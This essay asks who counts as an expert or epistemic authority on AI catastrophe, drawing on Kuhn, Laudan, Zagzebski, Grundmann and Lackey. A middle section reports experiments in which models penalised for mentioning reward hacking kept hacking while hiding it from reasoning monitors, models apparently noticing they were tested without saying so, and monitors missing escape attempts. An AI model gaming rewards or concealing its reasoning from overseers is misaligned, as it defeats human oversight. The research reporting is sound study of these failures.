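Work that gives no answer can help too. The unit distance problem is still partly open because Sawin has raised the number of unit-distance pairs known to be achievable among *n* points to about *n*^1.014, but the best proven upper limit is about *n*^(4/3). *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) describes an attempt to show that this limit is too high. Senger worked on it mostly between 2015 and 2021, then got stuck. Another mathematician might complete the argument or learn from the paper not to try it.

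Croce says that experts *can* contribute by offering true answers, which allows for other ways of contributing, and he values curiosity because it leads people to ask good questions. So we could count someone as an expert if they can improve a field's questions, build tools for answering them, or eliminate errors.

Eliminating errors is the smallest change, because whoever finds an error has established a truth, though perhaps a minor one. Suppose someone shows that a well-known argument for AI catastrophe uses "goal" in two different senses. Others can check this now, but it doesn't show that catastrophe won't happen, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

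If providing tools counts as progress, the mathematicians who helped biology again qualify as experts in it. Croce could exclude them when progress required a true answer to a biological question, but the equation they solved is clearly a tool. He would now have to require understanding of the domain as a separate condition, because it would no longer follow from the ability to make progress. That seems acceptable, but then the function of experts no longer determines who is one.

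Improved questions are the hardest to assess. A phrenologist might have replaced the vague question of whether the skull reveals character with precise questions about which bump corresponds to which trait. Other phrenologists would have called this progress, although it brought nobody closer to understanding personality. If only a field's members judge which questions are better, then under the weakened account people qualify as experts by refining questions that rest on a mistake.

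One way to prevent this is to require an expert to have true answers to some of the domain's disputed questions, though not to the largest one. A phrenologist who predicted people's behaviour from their skulls would have failed this test. It is a separate question whether alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, has enough smaller questions to apply the test.

But success on the smaller questions may not carry over to the largest one. Specialists in discrete geometry had answered many hard questions before May 2026, and would count as experts on almost any account. Most of them seem to have believed Erdős's conjecture, and Gowers recalls that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. A layperson who adopted the specialists' opinion would have been wrong. This one case doesn't show how often experts are mistaken about the open questions in their fields.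 Still, someone could greatly improve the arguments about AI catastrophe, and so be an expert on the weakened account, without being more likely than their colleagues to be right about whether it will happen.

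## Can a field without agreed methods have experts of this kind?

Many AI alignment researchers call their field *preparadigmatic*, meaning that its members do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. Mathematicians can agree that a proof is valid even if they disagree about how much it matters, but alignment researchers often have nothing comparable to agree on. This makes Croce's account difficult to apply, because it defines experts by their ability to contribute to a domain's progress, and it is hard to see how anyone could identify those people if the field's members can't agree on what progress would be.

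### Before the first paradigm

The term *paradigm* comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. His 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* defines it as an achievement impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's work on optics is one of his examples. Before Newton, some writers thought that light was particles given off by objects, others that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others that the eye gave something off too. Each school emphasised the observations its own theory explained best. Nobody could take the foundations for granted, so writers each started from the beginning and often responded to the other schools as much as they studied nature.

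The study of electricity was in a similar state in the early eighteenth century. One group of researchers thought attraction was fundamental and explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Another thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic. Both had trouble explaining conduction. A third group explained conduction by treating electricity as a fluid, but had trouble with attraction and repulsion. The groups also lacked a shared set of facts. Early descriptions of electricity hardly ever mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce seemed mechanical rather than electrical.

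Kuhn nevertheless insists that the people in these schools were scientists, even if their combined work was "something less than science". All the early schools of optics contributed ideas or techniques that Newton later used. On Croce's definition, then, some of their members were experts, because they could advance the subject. But their contemporaries would have struggled to identify them.

### Is alignment such a field?

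Alignment researchers have mostly argued about this question on the online forums where much of their work first appears. They call the field preparadigmatic partly because it divides into schools attached to particular people or laboratories. Readers often identify which school a new piece of work belongs to by checking who wrote it, which they rarely need to do in a settled field such as computational complexity.

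Another reason is that researchers reject one another's methods as well as one another's results. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is sceptical of the highly mathematical research of Paul Christiano, who used to lead the alignment team at OpenAI. The essay praises some of his earlier ideas, but argues that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and intuition, not sophisticated theory. A new theorem would not settle that disagreement, because the doubt is about whether such theorems will help. Some who accept the label therefore expect the field to throw away most of what it has produced so far.

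Others object to the label, or to what people infer from it. One complaint is that it encourages researchers to spend their time explaining their outlooks to each other, as if a paradigm were a compromise between outlooks. Kuhn argued that a paradigm wins support by solving problems that rival schools already recognise as pressing. An alignment researcher who followed this account would try to solve the problems that other schools most want solved. Other researchers doubt that the field needs a single paradigm.

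The label may also fit some parts of the field better than others. *Interpretability* researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, can experiment on real systems. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the company Goodfire, describes one way of doing interpretability as "rapid normal science". Kuhn used *normal science* to mean detailed work that takes a paradigm for granted.

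### Counting solved problems

Kuhn explains why progress is hard to certify before a field has a paradigm. Each school sees its own successful work as progress. For example, a theologian who develops a doctrine in more detail has made progress only according to people who accept the doctrine. Progress becomes much easier to see once no rival schools question the field's aims and standards.

Even then, Kuhn does not think progress brings scientists closer to the truth. He measures it by how many puzzles a science can solve and how significant they are, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains. He compares science to evolution, in which organisms adapt to their surroundings without approaching an ideal organism. The philosopher Karl Popper, by contrast, held that successive theories may approach the truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific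 Progress*. Croce's reference to "true answers" puts him closer to Popper. If Croce adopted Kuhn's view instead, an expert on alignment would be someone good at solving the puzzles that alignment researchers set each other. A minister would then need another reason to think that person knew what AI was going to do.

Larry Laudan also measured progress by problems solved, but his version may suit a divided field better. According to *In praise of truth and substantive rationality*, a commentary on his book *Progress and Its Problems*, Laudan holds that science aims to solve problems, which are either empirical, such as explaining an observation, or conceptual, such as removing a contradiction from a theory. He argues that we should judge theories by the number and importance of the problems they solve, and evaluate whole research traditions rather than single theories. In principle, we could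 do this for several competing traditions before any of them had won.

The difficulty is deciding which problems are important. Suppose one school of alignment has found ten ways to catch present-day models cheating, and another has proved one theorem about idealised agents. If the second school thinks present-day models are a poor guide to future ones, it may value its theorem above all ten of the other school's results. The two schools will then disagree about which is ahead. Laudan's measure is most useful when rival schools agree beforehand that a problem matters and on what would count as solving it. A few questions in alignment come close to meeting these conditions.

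### Does a penalty remove cheating or hide it?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this text, or have another model read it, to check for plans to cheat. One kind of cheating is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, a model that should write a working program might write one that only passes the tests. Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions such a plan may train it to stop cheating, or it may train it to cheat without mentioning the plan.

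In early 2025, researchers at OpenAI penalised a model that did programming tasks for writing about its plans to cheat. The model largely stopped writing about them but often went on cheating.

Google then accidentally found a similar case. In a small training run that produced no released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in its solutions. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working.

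The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. If the model began with 1,000 hacks and the 26 per cent increase applies to the hacks themselves, the number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459. A monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned, but no others, would have missed about four times as many at the end as at the start.

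The penalty, rather than continued training alone, probably caused models to mention hacking less. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable Google run where the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. This comparison is weaker evidence about why the hacking itself increased, since a model can learn to hack more just because hacking earns a higher score.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. One small run can't show that such penalties always do more to hide cheating than to prevent it, and a different penalty might work better. But two companies have now found that a penalty can hide cheating. People who think talk of catastrophe is overblown have no special reason to reject this finding, because the evidence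 comes from the model's solutions, not from any theory about what future AI will want.

### Can anyone fully explain a neural network?

If a model's written reasoning can mislead, developers might look at its internal workings instead. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand these completely, by breaking networks down into components that people can interpret and describing how they work together. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account had proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Smith and colleagues had described a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Understanding models' internal workings has also become more urgent, because Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's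 newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Part of the difficulty concerns *neurons*, the simple units that make up a network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three reasons why researchers gave up on explaining language models neuron by neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, the way a network represents a concept seems to change from one layer to the next, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. In one image model, for example, a neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If that is right, researchers have to train a second model to separate these concepts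 before they can study the first model.

Cammarata used to accept this explanation but now argues that it was based on misread evidence. The image model that supplied many of the early examples had design faults that made its later layers hard to interpret. In newer models without these faults, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to language models. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes neurons respond and what they contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron does the same thing in answers on two unrelated topics, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In both, it helps the model produce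 the word "John".

Interpretability researchers therefore still disagree about what the basic units of an explanation should be, much as early students of electricity disagreed about whether repulsion was basic. If Cammarata is right, some researchers spent years getting better at unpacking networks that mostly did not need unpacking. That would be progress by their own school's standards, but it is unclear whether it should count as advancing the domain. An important difference from the early disputes about electricity is that researchers on both sides can switch off the same neuron in the same model and see what changes.

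Some methods do not depend on settling this dispute. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal state in words, and another to reconstruct that state from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must carry information about the state, but it could still mislead a human reader because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. The method revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently registered that it was being tested without mentioning it, and other techniques supported this interpretation. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

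### Phrenologists also made progress

A sceptic might be unimpressed by this activity, since phrenologists also thought they were making progress. Kuhn's remark about the theologian suggests that members of any school will think so, whether or not they are studying something real.

A better test than a school's own opinion is whether it can do something that outsiders have to acknowledge. The researchers who thought electricity was a fluid tried to store it in a bottle, which made little sense on the rival theories. The result was the Leyden jar, which at least two people invented independently in the 1740s. The jar gave people a shock whether or not they believed in an electrical fluid. The jar, and Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining it, did much to turn a group of competing schools into a science.

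Alignment researchers can get a similar advantage by setting themselves tests whose right answers are known in advance. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's internal state did better than agents that couldn't.

The comparison with the Leyden jar also shows the limits of such a test. The fluid theory led to a real discovery even though, as Kuhn points out, it could hardly account for the known facts about attraction and repulsion. Similarly, someone might be good at finding flaws that other researchers have planted in a model but be wrong about how dangerous AI would behave. Flaws that develop unintentionally may also be harder to find than planted ones. A critic can therefore accept that these results answer the objection for the questions tested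 and still think that the alignment researchers' broader account of AI is no better than phrenology.

### People who already believe in the danger

Another objection is that people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into alignment research, which could explain why safety researchers were the most worried group in Field's survey. Similarly, most theologians presumably believed in God before they studied theology, so their belief is not much evidence that God exists.

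Self-selection could have a large effect. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 computer scientists are worried about AI catastrophe, and that 20 per cent of the worried group but only 2 per cent of the others take up alignment research. The new field has 20 worried members and 18 who are not. More than half its members are worried, compared with a tenth of all the computer scientists, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

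One reply is that people in the field sometimes change their minds in the other direction. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety after concluding that current strategies would be enough.

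These cases show that people who work on the subject can become less worried. But Garriga-Alonso's departure illustrates how the problem can get worse. If half of the 18 unworried researchers in the example left because they saw no point in staying, 20 of the remaining 29, or 69 per cent, would be worried. A survey of the field would then find more concern than before, even though the people who left might have had good reasons for their optimism.

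A better reply is that selection affects researchers' opinions much more than it affects the outcome of a well-designed experiment. If worried people had run Google's comparison, they would have had to count the same hacks. Their worries could still influence which experiments they run, which results they publish and how they describe them. Sceptics can guard against this by helping to design the tests and agreeing beforehand on what each outcome would mean. This reply only works for questions that an experiment can answer, so the objection still applies fully to an average of alignment researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

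### From hidden cheating to catastrophe

The research on reasoning penalties bears on that probability, but only through one step in an argument. In one possible route to catastrophe, an AI system tries to escape human control, monitors miss the attempt, and the attempt succeeds disastrously. An optimist might give these steps probabilities of 20, 30 and 10 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened, which multiply to 0.6 per cent. A pessimist might say 90, 30 and 80 per cent, which multiply to 21.6 per cent.

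Now suppose both conclude from new experiments that monitors are twice as likely to miss an attempt as they had thought. The optimist's total rises to 1.2 per cent and the pessimist's to 43.2 per cent. Both have learned something from experts on monitoring, but the pessimist's figure is still 36 times the optimist's because they disagree about the other two steps. An expert on monitoring may know no more about those steps than they do.

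A reassuring result could do more to bring the two people closer to agreement. If researchers showed that monitors would miss only 1 per cent of attempts, both totals would fall below 1 per cent, whatever the two people thought about the other steps. Technical research could therefore settle much of the disagreement about this route. But the result would have to hold for systems much more capable than any researchers can test today, and it would not cover other routes, such as the deliberate use of AI to cause mass deaths.

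On the research-oriented account, some people are already experts on questions such as how a penalty changes what a model writes, whether a given method can find a planted flaw, and what a particular neuron contributes to a model's answers. Researchers from rival schools can check their work on these questions. It is less settled whether anyone will ever explain a large network completely, and each school will name a different expert if an outsider asks for one on that question.

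Researchers will also be able to answer some currently unanswerable questions in stages as new models appear, such as whether people will still be able to monitor AI systems as they become more capable. Someone who predicted in 2025 that written reasoning would become a less reliable guide has been right so far about some leading models. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher who keeps making correct predictions of this kind, and can explain them, would have a growing claim to expertise on how well people can oversee AI. Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe cannot be tested this way, because new models will not produce a series of catastrophes to check them against.

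## Is being an expert the same as having authority over what others believe?

Suppose a researcher becomes an expert on how well people can oversee AI, and so knows more than most people about a range of questions. Whether a particular minister should adopt the researcher's opinion on one of those questions still depends on whether the researcher is an *epistemic authority* for the minister, meaning someone so much better placed to judge the matter that their opinion gives the minister a reason to share it.

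Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, argues that people can have authority over what others believe without being experts. Most parents are authorities on elementary algebra for their young children, as the grandmother was for her grandson on how fish breathe. Authority, unlike expertise, also depends on the listener. An immunologist may be an authority on vaccines for a plumber but not for an equally good immunologist. The gap between the two people also has to be fairly large. Jäger doubts that we would call someone who is right 80 per cent of the time an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time.

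Philosophers disagree about whether someone must be recognised as an authority to be one. Thomas Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, argues that the listener must have good reason to believe that the other person is a superior expert. If simply believing that someone is better placed to know were enough, every successful cult leader would be an authority, and if being better placed were enough, people would have authorities they had never heard of. Grundmann thinks that authority needs recognition but expertise does not. This seems right, because Wegener could be an expert on continental drift while geologists mocked him, but a farmer who had heard only the mockery had no reason to believe him.

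### From commands to beliefs

The current debate about epistemic authority grew out of political philosophy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz asks what could give one person the right to tell another what to do. On his *service conception*, authorities exist to serve the people they direct. Normally, you have authority over me if I would act better on the reasons that already apply to me by following your directives than by trying to work out what to do myself.

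Raz uses the example of two people who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute. The arbitrator should decide by considering the reasons on each side. The two people should then act on her decision and not on their own view of those reasons, or there was no point in asking her. Her decision is a *preemptive* reason because it replaces the reasons she considered.

Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief in a 2012 book. According to Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Zagzebski gives two ways to justify treating someone as an authority. I may conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. Or I may judge that a belief I take from them is more likely to survive my own careful reflection than one I work out myself. In either case, Zagzebski holds that the authority's belief "replaces my other reasons relevant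 to believing" the claim, a thesis called *preemption*.

Under preemption, people can remember their own reasons but don't use them to decide what to do or believe. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that she is in a hurry and that a fine would be expensive, but she doesn't weigh these things before braking. Similarly, a patient can remember what he read online about his symptoms without letting it affect whether he believes the doctor.

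### The argument from accuracy

The main argument for preemption, which Zagzebski takes from Raz, is that people who mix their own judgement with an authority's will make more mistakes. Suppose an expert and a layperson each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The expert is right 80 per cent of the time and the layperson 60 per cent, and their errors are independent. On average, the results will be:

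| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson right | 48 | 12 |
| Layperson wrong | 32 | 8 |

A layperson who always follows the expert gets 80 answers right. Her own answer would differ from the expert's on 44 questions, and the expert is right on 32 of those. If she goes with her own answer on a random half of the 44, she loses 16 correct answers and gains 6, so she gets 70 right.

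Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to choose green on about 75 per cent of trials, which makes them right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

The argument works only if the layperson has good reason to think the expert is right more often than she is on questions of this kind. Suppose two people both claim to be experts, one is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, and she can't tell which is which. If she picks one at random and always follows that person, she can expect to be right 60 per cent of the time, which is no better than relying on herself. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no track record she could use to work out who is more accurate.

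Even when the layperson knows the expert's accuracy, the argument may not establish preemption. Lackey points out that someone could weigh her own reasons and still follow the expert every time, if she gave the expert's opinion enough weight. In the example above, correct weighing would have this result. If the layperson starts at even odds and the expert says yes, the odds of yes rise to 4 to 1. If her own reasoning points to no, they fall to 8 to 3, a probability of 73 per cent, so she still sides with the expert and gets 80 answers right.

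Weighing also makes her confidence more accurate. When she and the expert agree, they are right 86 per cent of the time, and when they disagree, the expert is right 73 per cent of the time. A layperson who ignored her own view would be 80 per cent confident in both cases. According to Jäger, Katherine Dormandy makes a similar but more general point that an authority's opinion together with an independent reason supports a belief better than the authority's opinion alone.

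Grundmann replies to Lackey that the weight given to an expert's view should reflect how trustworthy the expert is compared with the layperson, rather than being set at whatever makes the expert's view prevail. Suppose the expert thinks a claim 55 per cent likely, the layperson thinks it 10 per cent likely, and the expert is twice as trustworthy. The weighted average is 40 per cent, so the layperson would still think the claim probably false, even though the expert thinks it probably true.

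This example shows that weighing and deferring can lead to different beliefs, but not that deferring is better. Whether the layperson should use her own reasons seems to depend on whether the expert has already taken them into account. If the expert has considered everything the layperson knows, 55 per cent is the more sensible figure, but if the layperson has good evidence that the expert lacks, 40 per cent may be.

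### Reasons the expert has already considered

Grundmann and Jan Constantin start from this point in their defence of preemption, *Epistemic Authority: Preemption Through Undercutting Defeat*. They argue that an authority's belief gives a layperson an *undercutting defeater*, a reason to stop relying on some piece of evidence. For example, a factory worker sees widgets that look red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. The worker can no longer use their appearance as evidence that they are red, however vividly red they look, even though the lamp doesn't show that they are some other colour.

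Grundmann argues that laypeople have no good use for their own reasoning in deciding what to believe when they have good reason to think that an expert has considered all of their relevant evidence and judged it rationally. In one of Grundmann's examples, Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic, takes a few seconds to say that 175,998 plus 22,453 is 198,451. If you do the sum yourself, you will either get the same answer, which changes nothing, or get a different one, which probably means you have made a mistake, so your calculation doesn't help you decide what to believe.

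Jäger objects that if an expert believes something partly for the same reason I do, I learn that my reason was a good one, which seems to further support the conclusion. I agree that I learn this, but it is mainly a reason to trust my own thinking more, and I don't see why it should make me more confident of the conclusion than the expert is.

Jäger's stronger objection is that experts often haven't considered everything a layperson knows. He retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully calculated a route for a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to take another route at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński followed him. The instructor knew the journey by heart, but may not have known what Bocheński's calculations were based on.

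Grundmann allows for such cases. In *Preemptive Authority* he says that an expert's opinion preempts a layperson's reasons only if the layperson has no reason to believe any of the following:

- that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks;
- that the expert's opinion depends on matters outside the expert's domain;
- that the evidence allows more than one equally rational answer.

So a patient who knows she is allergic to penicillin, and can see that the doctor hasn't opened her file, doesn't have to set that knowledge aside.

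With these exceptions, preemption is hard to distinguish in practice from some of its critics' views. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects preemption and argues that people should weigh the outputs of reliable AI systems with their other evidence. But he also says they should defer by default unless, for example, the question lies outside the system's tested domain, a comparable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider. Grundmann would accept most of these exceptions.

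### When an authority says something outrageous

The two sides still disagree about what to do when an authority says something that sounds obviously false. Lackey imagines a woman who regards her pastor as an authority on morality and is told by him that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, it seems she should believe him, despite everything she knows about women and men.

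Zagzebski says that a patient can stop regarding a doctor as an authority if the doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Lackey replies that the patient could reach this conclusion only by comparing the prescription with what he already knows about pills, which is the weighing that preemption was supposed to rule out. She also asks how the prescription could strike him as outrageous if he has set that knowledge aside.

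Grundmann can answer the last point, because reasons that we shouldn't rely on can still affect how things seem to us. A stick half in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. But he agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's patient can't use reasons that the doctor's word has preempted. He therefore limits preemption to reasons within the expert's own domain. A layperson can still consider what other experts say, whether the expert's claims contradict one another, and what other sciences imply. If a weather forecaster predicts a rain of potatoes, we can reject the forecast using what we know of physics.

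The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg, for example, denied that a virus causes AIDS and influenced health policy in South Africa. Laypeople couldn't assess his biology, but they could find out that his colleagues had examined his arguments and rejected them. In *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026), Grundmann builds this distinction into a general theory and replies to the ten most common objections to preemption. He wants to let an expert's word override a layperson's reasoning about the subject without putting experts beyond scrutiny. In his earlier paper, he allows laypeople to scrutinise such things as an expert's credentials and reputation, and signs that the expert is biased, bribed or drunk.

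Grundmann accepts the uncomfortable consequence that in an isolated community that knows of no other doctors or moral teachers, it could be rational to believe the doctor about the 4,000 pills and the pastor about women. But his own conditions may allow a better answer about the pastor. The woman has spent her life among women and men and has seen how honestly and kindly they behave. She has good reason to think that the pastor hasn't considered all this evidence, so his word doesn't preempt it. That answer doesn't help the patient, who may have no relevant evidence that the doctor lacks.

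Lackey would prefer a simpler rule, such as following an authority except when what they say is highly doubtful. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how often laypeople are right when they feel sure that an expert is wrong. Suppose the layperson in the earlier example feels sure in ten of the 44 disagreements and overrides the expert only in those. Her total rises from 80 to 82 if she is right in six of the ten, but falls to 78 if she is right in four.

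Grundmann doubts that she would be right often enough. He cites work by the psychologist David Dunning suggesting that people who know little about a subject often don't realise it and judge their own competence by unreliable signs. He also gives the example of the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens another door with no car behind it and offers the chance to switch. Switching wins whenever the first choice was wrong, which is two times in three, but in experiments about 85 per cent of people stay with their first choice because the odds seem equal. Feeling sure is evidently a poor guide to puzzles about probability, but it may be a good guide in more obvious cases, such as whether anyone should take 4,000 pills an hour. Grundmann admits that how often she would be right is an empirical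 question, and the answer probably varies by domain.

Lackey's later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, raises the further problem of experts who abuse people's trust. Jäger mentions Larry Nassar, a doctor for USA Gymnastics who sexually abused at least 265 girls and young women. On Grundmann's view, a patient could still rely on her own experience of what a doctor did to her, since the doctor has no better access to that. But whether a procedure is a genuine treatment is a medical question, and if she had to set aside her doubts because a doctor said it was, she would lose an important protection.

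### Experts as advisers

Lackey also worries about people who defer to an authority for years and then lose faith in it. They have had no need to collect evidence, listen to opposing views or practise reasoning about the subject, so they may have no reasons of their own to rely on.

Grundmann thinks laypeople can usually turn to another expert. He worries more that the community would eventually run out of experts if laypeople never learned to reason about a subject. He suggests that people practise this reasoning without basing their beliefs on the results. For example, an amateur can believe a theorem because a mathematician says it is true, and still try to prove it to understand why. This seems a good reply, because preemption restricts what people base their beliefs on, not what they study. But people who never have to use their own judgement may not bother to develop it.

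Lackey instead proposes treating experts as *advisers*. An adviser's testimony is always one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest, though it is sometimes strong enough to settle the matter. Jurors who hear an expert from each side have to treat them this way. Hospital ethics consultants usually help doctors and families think through their options rather than telling them what to do.

An adviser must also be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, the oncologist Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She is right, but she knows this only because a colleague told her the diagnosis, without describing the test results. Lackey thinks Matilda shouldn't simply assert the diagnosis, because the patient expects her to be able to explain it. If only the reliability of her word mattered, she would have done nothing wrong.

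Lackey argues that the adviser model makes it easier to find an expert when experts disagree, because a layperson who can't tell who is right can still tell who explains the issues clearly and listens to her concerns. That is true, but an adviser who does both can still be wrong. Lackey agrees that a wholly unreliable person is not an expert, however well they explain things. A layperson who wants to know what to believe therefore needs some evidence that the adviser is reliable, especially when she can't assess the arguments herself. Lackey replies that someone who knows nothing about gunshot residue may still have plenty of evidence about the reliability of the forensic scientist she consults. If so, the adviser model depends on the same information as the argument from accuracy.

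### Authorities who help people understand

People consult authorities to understand a subject as well as to find out what is true. Jäger describes a *Socratic* authority, who helps others understand by giving them new reasons and showing them how their existing ones fit together. Preemption would defeat this purpose, because a good teacher wants pupils to see which of their reasons are good and where they went wrong, rather than abandon their reasons and repeat the teacher's conclusion.

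This fits Croce's distinction between the roles of expert and authority. According to Jäger, Croce holds that a Socratic authority needs novice-oriented virtues, such as intellectual generosity, rather than the research virtues an expert needs.

Jäger and Zagzebski may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Jäger says someone can be an authority with respect to one good, such as knowledge, but not another, such as understanding. A Socratic authority who doesn't know the answer gives us no reason to believe one answer over another, so there is nothing to preempt our own reasons. Preemption could still be correct when we want to know a mathematician's theorem but have no time to understand it.

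### Authority on one question at a time

Someone can be an expert in a domain and still have little authority on some of its questions. Arnon Keren explains in *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) that expertise covers a whole domain, while authority on a particular question depends on how well founded the person's belief about that question is. A cardiologist who gives an opinion about a patient before seeing the test results is still an expert on hearts, but her opinion may not yet give anyone much reason to believe it.

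The same was true of the specialists who believed Erdős's conjecture without a proof. A layperson had reason to trust them about what mathematicians had already established, but much less reason to trust their guess about the conjecture. Similarly, a researcher may have authority on whether a monitor catches planted misbehaviour in today's AI models but little or none on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

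This means a layperson has to do more than find an expert. A doctorate or a list of publications is evidence of someone's competence across a domain, but it doesn't show how good their grounds are for a particular opinion. An honest expert can help by saying which of their opinions rest on strong evidence and which are guesses. Keren also sees a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing that person on their authority. On Grundmann's view, part of the answer is that a layperson can use evidence from outside the domain to choose an expert, and set aside only her own reasons within it.

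An expert's authority can also depend on what other experts say. Suppose two equally qualified economists contradict each other about the effects of a tax, and a voter has no other evidence about which is right. Both are still experts, but neither gives the voter enough reason to believe them on this question.

Authority depends on how well placed someone is to answer the question, so people with no expertise can have it and experts can lack it. Someone who phones a meteorologist from another country to say that the sun is shining there is an authority on that for the meteorologist. A secretary who sat in on an AI company's safety meeting may have authority for an outside professor on what the engineers said. A patient knows better than any scan could show whether her back hurts, so her doctor should take her word for it.

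## What can laypeople get from experts on AI catastrophe?

A minister can accept that nobody has shown authority on whether AI will cause a catastrophe and still want to consult people who have studied the question for years. The minister might want an answer to adopt, as defenders of preemption recommend when a real authority is available, or an opinion to weigh with other evidence, as Lackey's adviser model suggests. Or the minister might only want to understand the dispute better. Adopting an opinion, or deciding how much weight to give it, requires some evidence of how accurate it is, and Goldman's five kinds of evidence are the obvious ones to consider.

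### Hinton and Bengio against LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. They now disagree about how dangerous that work is. Hinton told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control, Forbes Australia reported in November 2026. Bengio has put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and LeCun below 1 per cent.

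The minister could start with Hinton's and LeCun's arguments. In August 2025 Hinton proposed that developers give AI systems something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own long-standing proposal to design AI systems that can pursue only the goals people give them, within built-in limits such as obedience and empathy. So they agree on more than their reputations suggest, and seem to differ mainly over how likely engineers are to succeed.

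The minister can't judge whether such limits would hold in a system far more capable than its designers. Watching who rebuts whom doesn't help either, because both have been answering critics for years.

Two of the three prizewinners are worried, but Goldman points out that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. Suppose Hinton and Bengio were each 1.5 times as likely to be worried if the danger is serious as if it isn't, and LeCun were 2.5 times as likely to dismiss it if it isn't serious as if it is. Even if all three had formed their views independently, someone who started at even odds should lean slightly towards LeCun, because 1.5 × 1.5 is less than 2.5. Nobody knows the real numbers. Other researchers' views don't settle the matter either, because the median estimate in the largest survey of them, 5 per cent, lies between Bengio's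 figure and LeCun's.

Both sides have excellent credentials. Goldman says we can infer that people trained by proven experts probably have comparable knowledge. LeCun did postdoctoral research with Hinton in the 1980s, so if this inference supports anyone here, it supports LeCun. But the prize was for building neural networks, so it doesn't show that any of the three can predict what societies will do with them.

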